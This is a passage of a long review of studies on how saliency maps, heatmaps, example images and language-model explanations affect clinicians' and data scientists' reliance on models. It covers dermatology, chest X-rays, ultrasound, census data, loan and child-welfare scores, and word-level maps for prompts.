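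This experiment didn't test saliency maps. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed that the model used only race and gender. They also showed whether the similar candidates had actually passed instead of what the model predicted for them, which helped hide how it treated Black men. The results are therefore a warning about irrelevant detail, and don't show that people would overlook discrimination if an explanation made it visible. A developer could still make a model seem more trustworthy by adding accuracy figures, charts and example cases around a saliency map, without giving users any better evidence about the model.

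## Heatmaps shown during skin diagnosis

After a clinic adopts a melanoma classifier, its doctors must still decide for each patient whether to follow the prediction. This decision is about reliance rather than trust, and a heatmap helps with it only if the heatmap tends to look different when the prediction is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. The detailed results come from the preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, summarises the study in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and the two rounded figures in that summary match the preprint.

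### Explanations that only argue for the prediction

Each layperson saw 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles, and said which was which. The classifier got ten of the 12 right. The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four diseases, such as Lyme disease or atopic dermatitis. A second classifier got roughly four in five of these right.

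Xu and colleagues randomly gave each person one of four displays. The simplest showed the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Each of the others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

Grad-CAM takes the grids of values that a late layer of the network computes, weights each grid by how much its values raise the score for the predicted class, and adds the grids together. It then sets negative values in the sum to zero and enlarges the result to cover the photograph as a heatmap.

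None of the three explanations was likely to reveal a wrong prediction. The heatmap marked only what counted towards the predicted class. The similar photographs all had the predicted diagnosis, whereas doctors in the heartbeat study could see when the neighbouring traces disagreed. GPT-4V was told to explain the reasons for the classifier's diagnosis but had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it argued for the diagnosis without showing how the classifier had reached it. When the classifier mistook one harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole didn't match.

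About half the participants diagnosed each photograph unaided before they saw the classifier's answer. The before-and-after comparisons use only this group, because the rest saw the answer straight away.

### Laypeople and moles

With the classifier's help, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | All photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
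|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

A useful explanation would increase the gains in the middle column and reduce the losses in the last one. Here, every explanation that increased the gains also increased the losses, which suggests that people followed the classifier more often without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

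For heatmaps, even this is uncertain. Their overall advantage over the bare prediction was far from significant (p = 0.725), as was the difference in how much the result depended on the classifier being right (p = 0.778). The only significant difference from the bare prediction was that the gap between the last two columns was 11.3 points wider with the language model's explanations (p = 0.032), although neither column differed significantly on its own. Xu and colleagues ran many comparisons, so this is modest evidence.

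They also asked three dermatologists to grade the explanations. When the classifier was wrong but the explanation was graded well, accuracy fell 12 points further with the language model than with heatmaps (p = 0.033). Xu and colleagues think that people get a complete story from fluent text but have to work out for themselves what the highlighted skin in a heatmap means. If so, heatmaps did less harm partly because they were less convincing.

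Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The classifier therefore reduced false alarms but did little to prevent missed cancers, which are the more dangerous mistake.

The overall figures also depend on how good the classifier was. If it is right for a share a of the photographs, and its advice raises accuracy by g points when right and lowers it by l points when wrong, the total change is

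change = a·g − (1 − a)·l.

With a = 10/12, the estimated gain from the bare prediction is 0.83 × 8.6 − 0.17 × 14.6 ≈ 4.7 points, close to the reported 4.8. If people responded the same way to a classifier that was right only half the time, the bare prediction, which ranked last in the experiment, would lower accuracy by 3.0 points, and the language model, which ranked first, would lower it by 3.9. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, making a similar point: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

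Laypeople had good reason to rely on the classifier as much as they did. Copying every prediction would have made them right 83% of the time, compared with the 75.8% that participants achieved. Those who were correct only on photographs the classifier got right had started with an accuracy of 65.8%, so following it was sensible for them. They needed a way to spot the two wrong predictions, and none of the displays provided one.

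### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

The first of the physicians' three diagnoses was right for 11.5% of the photographs before they saw the classifier's answer and for about 33% afterwards. The share with the right answer anywhere in the three diagnoses rose from 16.1% to about 60%. The next table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Display | First diagnosis right | Right answer among three | Confidence |
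|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 | +1.8 (p = 0.131) |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 | +2.8 (p = 0.019) |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 | +2.4 (p = 0.066) |
| Language model's explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 | +3.5 (p = 0.003) |

Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of their first diagnoses, but the difference from each of the other displays could be due to chance, and heatmaps came out ahead when all three diagnoses counted. The last row labels in the preprint's table of three-diagnosis results seem to be in the wrong order, but matching the printed differences to the gains shows that none of these differences was significant either.

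The experiment doesn't establish that heatmaps make either physicians or laypeople more confident than a prediction alone. Physicians' confidence rose significantly with heatmaps and not with bare predictions, but the two increases differed by only one point, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.569). Laypeople's confidence rose significantly with the bare prediction, by 1.9 points, but not with heatmaps.

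The classifier's wrong predictions hardly changed physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues claim that medical training helped them resist the mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the physicians had little accuracy to lose. A physician who would have named the wrong disease anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the classifier's wrong answer. Laypeople chose between two answers and started near 70%, so their accuracy had much more room to fall.

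The researchers tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share of people who answered correctly only when the classifier was right was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). This supports the researchers' view, but the measure also includes people who ignored the classifier and failed on the difficult photographs. Comparing people's typed answers with the classifier's wrong answers would show more directly who had followed it.

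The physicians' caution also limited their accuracy. If they had copied the classifier's answer, their first diagnosis would have been right about 80% of the time, far more often than it was with the classifier's help. Perhaps they listed its suggestion second or third because they didn't want to give up their own. Showing them heatmaps didn't lead them to make more use of its advice.

Columbia DBMI says the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians among those given language-model explanations was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first, but this difference wasn't significant. The order also didn't significantly affect the physicians' final accuracy.

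### Chest X-rays and biased models

Bad advice can greatly reduce physicians' accuracy when they are more accurate to begin with. In an experiment on chest X-rays, 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians each read eight cases with a simulated AI assistant that was right about six of them. In half of the experimental conditions, the assistant drew boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. In the other half, it showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

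| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy, advice right | Physicians' accuracy, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Each X-ray was shown with correct advice to some physicians and incorrect advice to others, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the fall. For an X-ray of a dislocated joint beside the collarbone, all 75 physicians who saw boxes and correct advice made the right diagnosis, compared with three of the 23 who saw boxes and incorrect advice.

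Boxes had a significant advantage when the advice was right, but their small disadvantage when it was wrong could be due to chance. Physicians agreed with the assistant faster when it used boxes, whether or not its advice was right. They didn't rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the effect.

Every physician saw one of the two kinds of explanation, so this doesn't show whether boxes are better or worse than none. The boxes also weren't real saliency maps. Three radiologists drew them to imitate a good system, and experts tend to trust a model whose map matches their own idea of where to look. The task made it easy to agree, too, because physicians could accept a diagnosis that was already filled in, whereas those in the skin experiment had to type their own.

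*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, suggests that a model's mistakes aren't easier to catch when it repeats them, even though users have several chances to notice the pattern. Each clinician judged whether nine patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Deliberately biased models reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from what it was without AI, and heatmaps didn't protect the clinicians from these models.

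The irrelevant features in these heatmaps should have been a warning. But the clinicians had a patient to diagnose, and the heatmap could only cast doubt on the model's answer without offering another. They would have had to notice the problem, conclude that the model was at fault rather than the heatmap, and return to their own judgement. The dermatologist who rejected the melanoma classifier had a much simpler job because she or he only had to look at sorted heatmaps and say whether the model was any good.

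### Dermatologists and sonographers

Explanations may be more useful when they use an expert's own vocabulary. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that gives dermatologists written reasons and shows them the relevant regions of the image. Dermatologists trusted this system more than a conventional one without explanations, and were more confident in their diagnoses when they used it. According to Xu and colleagues, the system made no significant difference to accuracy.

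In a later experiment that tracked dermatologists' eye movements, explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over an AI system without them. The dermatologists' eyes also stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement took more mental effort. A specialist who reads that a lesion has a particular feature can look for it in the marked region. A heatmap alone shows her where to look but not what to look for, and a layperson may not recognise the feature even when it is named. This could explain why the dermatologists benefited and Xu and colleagues' participants didn't, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

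Averages can also hide large differences between users. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They normally calculate it from measurements, so judging it by eye was unfamiliar. Each person judged 65 images alone, then with a model's estimates, then with explanations as well, waiting at least a day between stages. The explanations used heatmaps to match parts of the image to parts of training images for which the fetal age was known.

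| | Alone | With estimates | With estimates and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The estimates clearly helped. The further improvement with explanations wasn't significant, and practice could have caused it because the explanations always came last. Six people became more accurate with the explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Confidence rose significantly at the last stage, but trust didn't change significantly.

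Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model. If p₁ is someone's first estimate, p₂ the estimate after advice and m the model's estimate, the weight of advice is

WoA = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m).

Someone who first estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and changes to 28 has a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the model's estimate. The average weight was 0.65 with estimates and 0.71 with explanations, which is not a significant increase.

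They also checked whether each move was justified. They counted reliance as appropriate if the person moved towards the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than the person's own, or didn't move towards it when its estimate was no closer. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases with estimates and 69.2% with explanations, again with no significant difference. The measure suits the question well because it compares the model with each user, and a model that is too poor for a specialist may still be worth following for a beginner.

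The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by following it more closely. The odd-looking explanations had lowered their reliance on the model, even though it was better at the task than they were. One participant, whose error grew by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another saw no need for explanations, because proof that the model was accurate was enough.

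Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between their rating and the change in error). This is more hopeful than the chest X-ray result, where physicians' ratings did not reflect the effect. But the correlation comes from ten people who gave their opinions afterwards, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

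### What one heatmap can add

A doctor looking at a heatmap wants to know how likely the prediction is to be right. Suppose the classifier is right 83% of the time, as it was for the laypeople, and take two invented rates: its heatmap looks sensible for 80% of right predictions and 70% of wrong ones. A sensible heatmap then raises the chance that the prediction is right from 83% to 85%, and an odd one lowers it to 76%. Even with an odd heatmap, the classifier would be more likely to be right than the average layperson working alone. Heatmaps would have to differ much more between right and wrong predictions before they should change many decisions.

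In this example, the doctor mostly needs the 83% figure, which no heatmap shows. It comes from testing the classifier on many cases, preferably ones like her patient's. Using the classifier for a while is a poor substitute, because someone who learnt that it had been right about 10 of 12 photographs could conclude only that its accuracy was probably between 52% and 98%.

Heatmaps can be more informative when someone reviews many of them together. For example, a reviewer who compares heatmaps and errors for several hundred patients over 80 can find out whether the model keeps making the same mistake with them. The clinician still can't tell from that review whether the model is right about the next patient, but can learn which patients call for extra caution.

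None of these experiments gave users the results of such a review. In a fair test, researchers would tell half the clinicians which kinds of patients the model tends to misdiagnose, show all the clinicians the same predictions and heatmaps, and count how many wrong and how many correct predictions each group rejected.

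## How practitioners choose and read saliency tools at work

The person reviewing a model usually picks the saliency method herself, so her verdict depends on which method she picks and how well she reads its output. Interviews and surveys suggest that practitioners often choose a method by its reputation, and that few can explain what the charts show.

### Choosing by popularity

For *Saliency Cards*, Boggust and colleagues interviewed three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. The radiologist had never used a saliency method. The other eight all chose methods by how popular they were in earlier work, and two also considered how easy a method was to implement. The eight rarely asked whether a method suited the task, and often worried that another method would have given more accurate results.

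Even people who build saliency methods chose them by popularity. One developer explained that new methods appear every day and that "reading all the papers is a difficult task that takes a lot of time". Popularity has some value as a guide, since researchers have tested integrated gradients, for example, much more than SIS. But a popular method can still be wrong for a particular job. The interviews can't show how common this habit is, because there were only nine participants and four came from the researchers' professional network.

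Boggust and colleagues propose documenting each saliency method on a "saliency card" that covers ten attributes. Six of these attributes are the most directly relevant to whether a saliency map can support trust in a model.

| Attribute | What it describes | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Whether the same input and model always give the same map | A radiologist may see only one map per X-ray |
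| Hyperparameter dependence | How much the map depends on settings the user must choose | A default setting may not suit medical images |
| Input sensitivity | Whether the map responds to changes in the input that affect the output, and ignores those that don't | A fairness researcher changes a person's race and checks whether the model uses it |
| Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes with the class it explains | A biologist compares how an antibody binds to different molecules |
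| Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model changes in a meaningful way | A researcher compares maps from different stages of training |
| Minimality | How few unnecessary features the map highlights | A biologist's colleagues have to read long sequences |

Splitting faithfulness into three kinds of sensitivity lets people discuss each kind separately. One developer at first expected every method to be faithful, but after going through the attributes, asked only for label and model sensitivity.

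The biologist doubted that anyone could properly test whether a saliency method is sensitive to the model. For example, the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 might change a redundant layer. The map should then stay much the same, but the test would count this against the method.

Interviewees could pick a method that matched their priorities after a few minutes with the cards. The study didn't test whether those methods led to better judgements about a model, for example by exposing a planted shortcut.

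### Two problems with X-rays

The radiologist worried about maps that change between runs, as LIME's can. A tiny area of an X-ray can decide a diagnosis, so if each run highlights a slightly different area, a single map could mislead a doctor. Comparing several maps might take too long. The radiologist was also uncomfortable with the variation because other medical technologies don't behave this way.

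One of the developers saw the same variation as an advantage. Different parts of an input may each be enough to produce the prediction, and repeated runs might reveal a shortcut that the first map didn't show. However, a difference between two LIME maps may be just sampling noise, and a stable map isn't necessarily faithful to the model.

Settings cause a different problem. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, which the user has to choose. If x_i is the value of pixel i and b_i is its value in the baseline, the pixel's score is

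IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt,

where f is the model's output and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. The integral is the average gradient along the way.

People often use a black baseline, so b_i = 0. But dark pixels on an X-ray can indicate a fracture. If a fracture pixel is also 0, then x_i − b_i is zero and so is the score, however much the model relies on the pixel. For example, if the average gradient is −4, the black baseline gives 0 × (−4) = 0. If the average gradient stayed the same, a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 would give −0.5 × (−4) = 2. But the grey baseline would give every mid-grey pixel a score of zero.

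A reviewer who didn't know this might reject a good model because its map didn't highlight the fracture. She might also approve a bad one, such as a skin classifier that relied on the black corners of some photographs, because a black baseline would hide that reliance too. The radiologist feared that a software vendor might not set such parameters properly, since medical images often differ from the research data people use to tune them.

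### Few highlighted features or all of them

The biologist wanted maps with few highlighted features because biochemists had to judge whether the highlighted amino acids made biological sense. The models' inputs were long chains of amino acids, and a map that highlighted hundreds of them could be impractical to check.

By contrast, another developer, who examined a few inputs by hand, feared that a minimal map would show only enough to produce the prediction and leave out a shortcut. For example, suppose a melanoma classifier can reach the same answer from either the lesion or a ruler beside it. A map that shows one sufficient set of pixels might highlight only the lesion, so the reviewer would not learn that the classifier can also use the ruler.

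The radiologist was used to noise in medical images and so didn't need minimal maps. This surprised the researchers, because it is often assumed in the literature that lay users want clean maps.

Practitioners may also have to accept noisier saliency maps to get them quickly enough. In Boggust and colleagues' tests, vanilla gradients took roughly a hundredth of a second per image and LIME took roughly ten seconds. At those rates, 100,000 maps would take about 17 minutes with vanilla gradients and nearly 12 days with LIME. One researcher the team interviewed might face this tradeoff because he or she computes maps for entire datasets, which Shared Interest also requires.

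### What data scientists misread

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 employees of a large technology company use charts to look for problems in a dataset and a model. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, so the charts scored features such as age and education instead of pixels.

Six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The charts plot those curves, so they show exactly how the model works. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory.

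The researchers had interviewed six data scientists about common problems and built these into the task. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The model learnt to predict unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
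| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on 1994 data but meant for current use | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The researchers planted four problems in the data, asked participants a question about each one, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing it. Even so, participants noticed a problem only 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

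One GAM user saw the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was perfectly faithful to the model, and the participant read it correctly but didn't ask why 38-year-olds would have such high incomes. A SHAP user trusted the tool because it was publicly available and "must be doing something right", which is much like choosing a method by popularity. Two others, by contrast, made little use of the tools because the explanations were less clear than they had expected.

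In these sessions, having a tool and feeling sure of it wasn't enough to find the problems. Everyone had a tool, so we can't tell whether people would have found more or fewer without one.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Only 5.6% of respondents accurately explained what the scores meant on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the two other kinds of chart. Around half didn't understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the true labels. Respondents read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

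About half the respondents saw charts that the researchers had falsified by rearranging the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, which Kaur and colleagues found reassuring, but they were no less confident in the explanations. Only the charts were wrong, so they blamed the model for a fault in the tool.

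The false charts also made no significant difference to whether people thought the model was ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favourably, often because of its performance figures or their own intuition.

People who read the charts more accurately and those with more experience tended to be appropriately cautious, giving lower deployment ratings. The link between experience and ratings was weak (r = −0.27) and came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. People who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (r = 0.49).

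### When two methods disagree

A reviewer can try to guard against a bad tool by using a second one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted toward refusal and one in which it counted against refusal. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, although the model and its prediction were the same.

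The interviewees cared most about which features came top, their order and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. If T₁ and T₂ are the sets of top k features from two methods, then

feature agreement = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k,

and rank agreement is the share of the k positions in which both methods list the same feature. Suppose one method lists prior offences, age and sex, and the other lists age, prior offences and race. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both lists.

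On a news story classifier, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Two saliency methods can disagree without either being faulty, because some methods, such as vanilla gradients and SIS, measure different things. Someone who knows what each method measures can use that knowledge to interpret the disagreement, but most participants in a second study didn't resolve disagreements that way.

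In that study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about criminal defendants. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on and why. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose another method, gradient times input, in only 7.0% of the disagreements that involved that method. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

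Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. This is judging faithfulness by alignment, and it can hide what a reviewer needs to find. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Someone who chose the explanation that looked more sensible would have missed this.

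Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different saliency methods agree more often. Practitioners would then have to choose between conflicting results less often, but agreement is weak evidence that the methods are faithful to the model. For example, in Clark and colleagues' experiment, several methods highlighted a watermark in networks that had never seen it during training.

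### Child-welfare screeners and a risk score

People who use a model's output in their daily work may want something different from what data scientists want. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who spend five to ten minutes deciding whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. A model gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. In an early trial, the screeners tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their judgement. One team wished it knew "how we got to the score".

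The researchers built a tool with several views of the model. The main one listed how much each feature had raised or lowered the score for the child in question, much as a saliency map scores the parts of a photograph. The model was linear, so if its features are treated as independent, the contribution of feature i is

c_i = w_i(x_i − x̄_i),

where w_i is the feature's weight, x_i its value for this child and x̄_i its average. Suppose each past referral adds 0.5 to the model's raw output and the average child has five. A child with two referrals would get a contribution of 0.5 × (2 − 5) = −1.5.

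Thirteen screeners used the tool for 73 case analyses and marked which views had helped. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience did 75 analyses.

| View | Marked helpful by screeners | Marked helpful by non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Changing a feature to see the new score | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Features and outcomes of past cases with a given score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
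| Overall importance of each feature | 0% | 0% |

Overall importance may still be useful, despite the result in the last row. The screeners had a few minutes to decide about one child, and they had said earlier that this view might suit training. It would be more relevant to an official deciding whether the county should adopt the model.

The figures also show only what people found helpful. The cases combined real descriptions with artificial data, so Zytek and colleagues couldn't measure whether the tool improved decisions.

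The screeners' most common reason for trusting the model more, given in 10 of 41 answers, was that the score agreed with their own view. This is a poor test, because a model that only repeats a screener's opinion adds nothing, and one that corrects her mistake would lose her trust. Some reasons for distrust were better. For example, one screener thought the case was a matter for the police, which the score didn't reflect.

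The list of contributions could also expose odd behaviour. One participant noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a child's risk score, and couldn't imagine why that would protect a child. The effect might have come from a quirk of record-keeping, like the false ages in the census data.

The final version shows only the ten largest contributions by default, because participants found the full list of more than 400 features too long. The shorter list is quicker to read, but a reviewer checking whether the model relies on shortcuts should open the full list.

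### Word-level maps for language models

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a tool for developers who work with long prompts in language-model applications. The tool highlights the parts of a prompt that influenced the output, and the developer can edit the prompt and immediately see what changes.

These maps can be hard to read because a language model generates many words, each with its own map. A 50-word prompt and a 20-word answer give a grid of 1,000 scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tested an interactive grid of this kind on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had limited experience with language models. A second AI model wrote the plain-language explanation shown beside the grid. The tool's two other pages showed how the model represents different tasks and how information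 moves through its layers.

The students gave the grid a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. Yet their average scores on the comprehension questions about the three pages ranged from 95% for novices to 100% for experts. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the written explanations helped novices keep up. The study can't establish this, because every student had the explanations and the questions were too easy to reveal much difference.

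The explanations weren't fully reliable either. Eidt and Feldhus checked their factual claims against the underlying data, partly using the same AI model that wrote the explanations. For the word-level maps, 181 of 204 claims passed. A student who found the grid confusing and relied on the text instead would have been reading explanations in which about one in nine claims failed the check.
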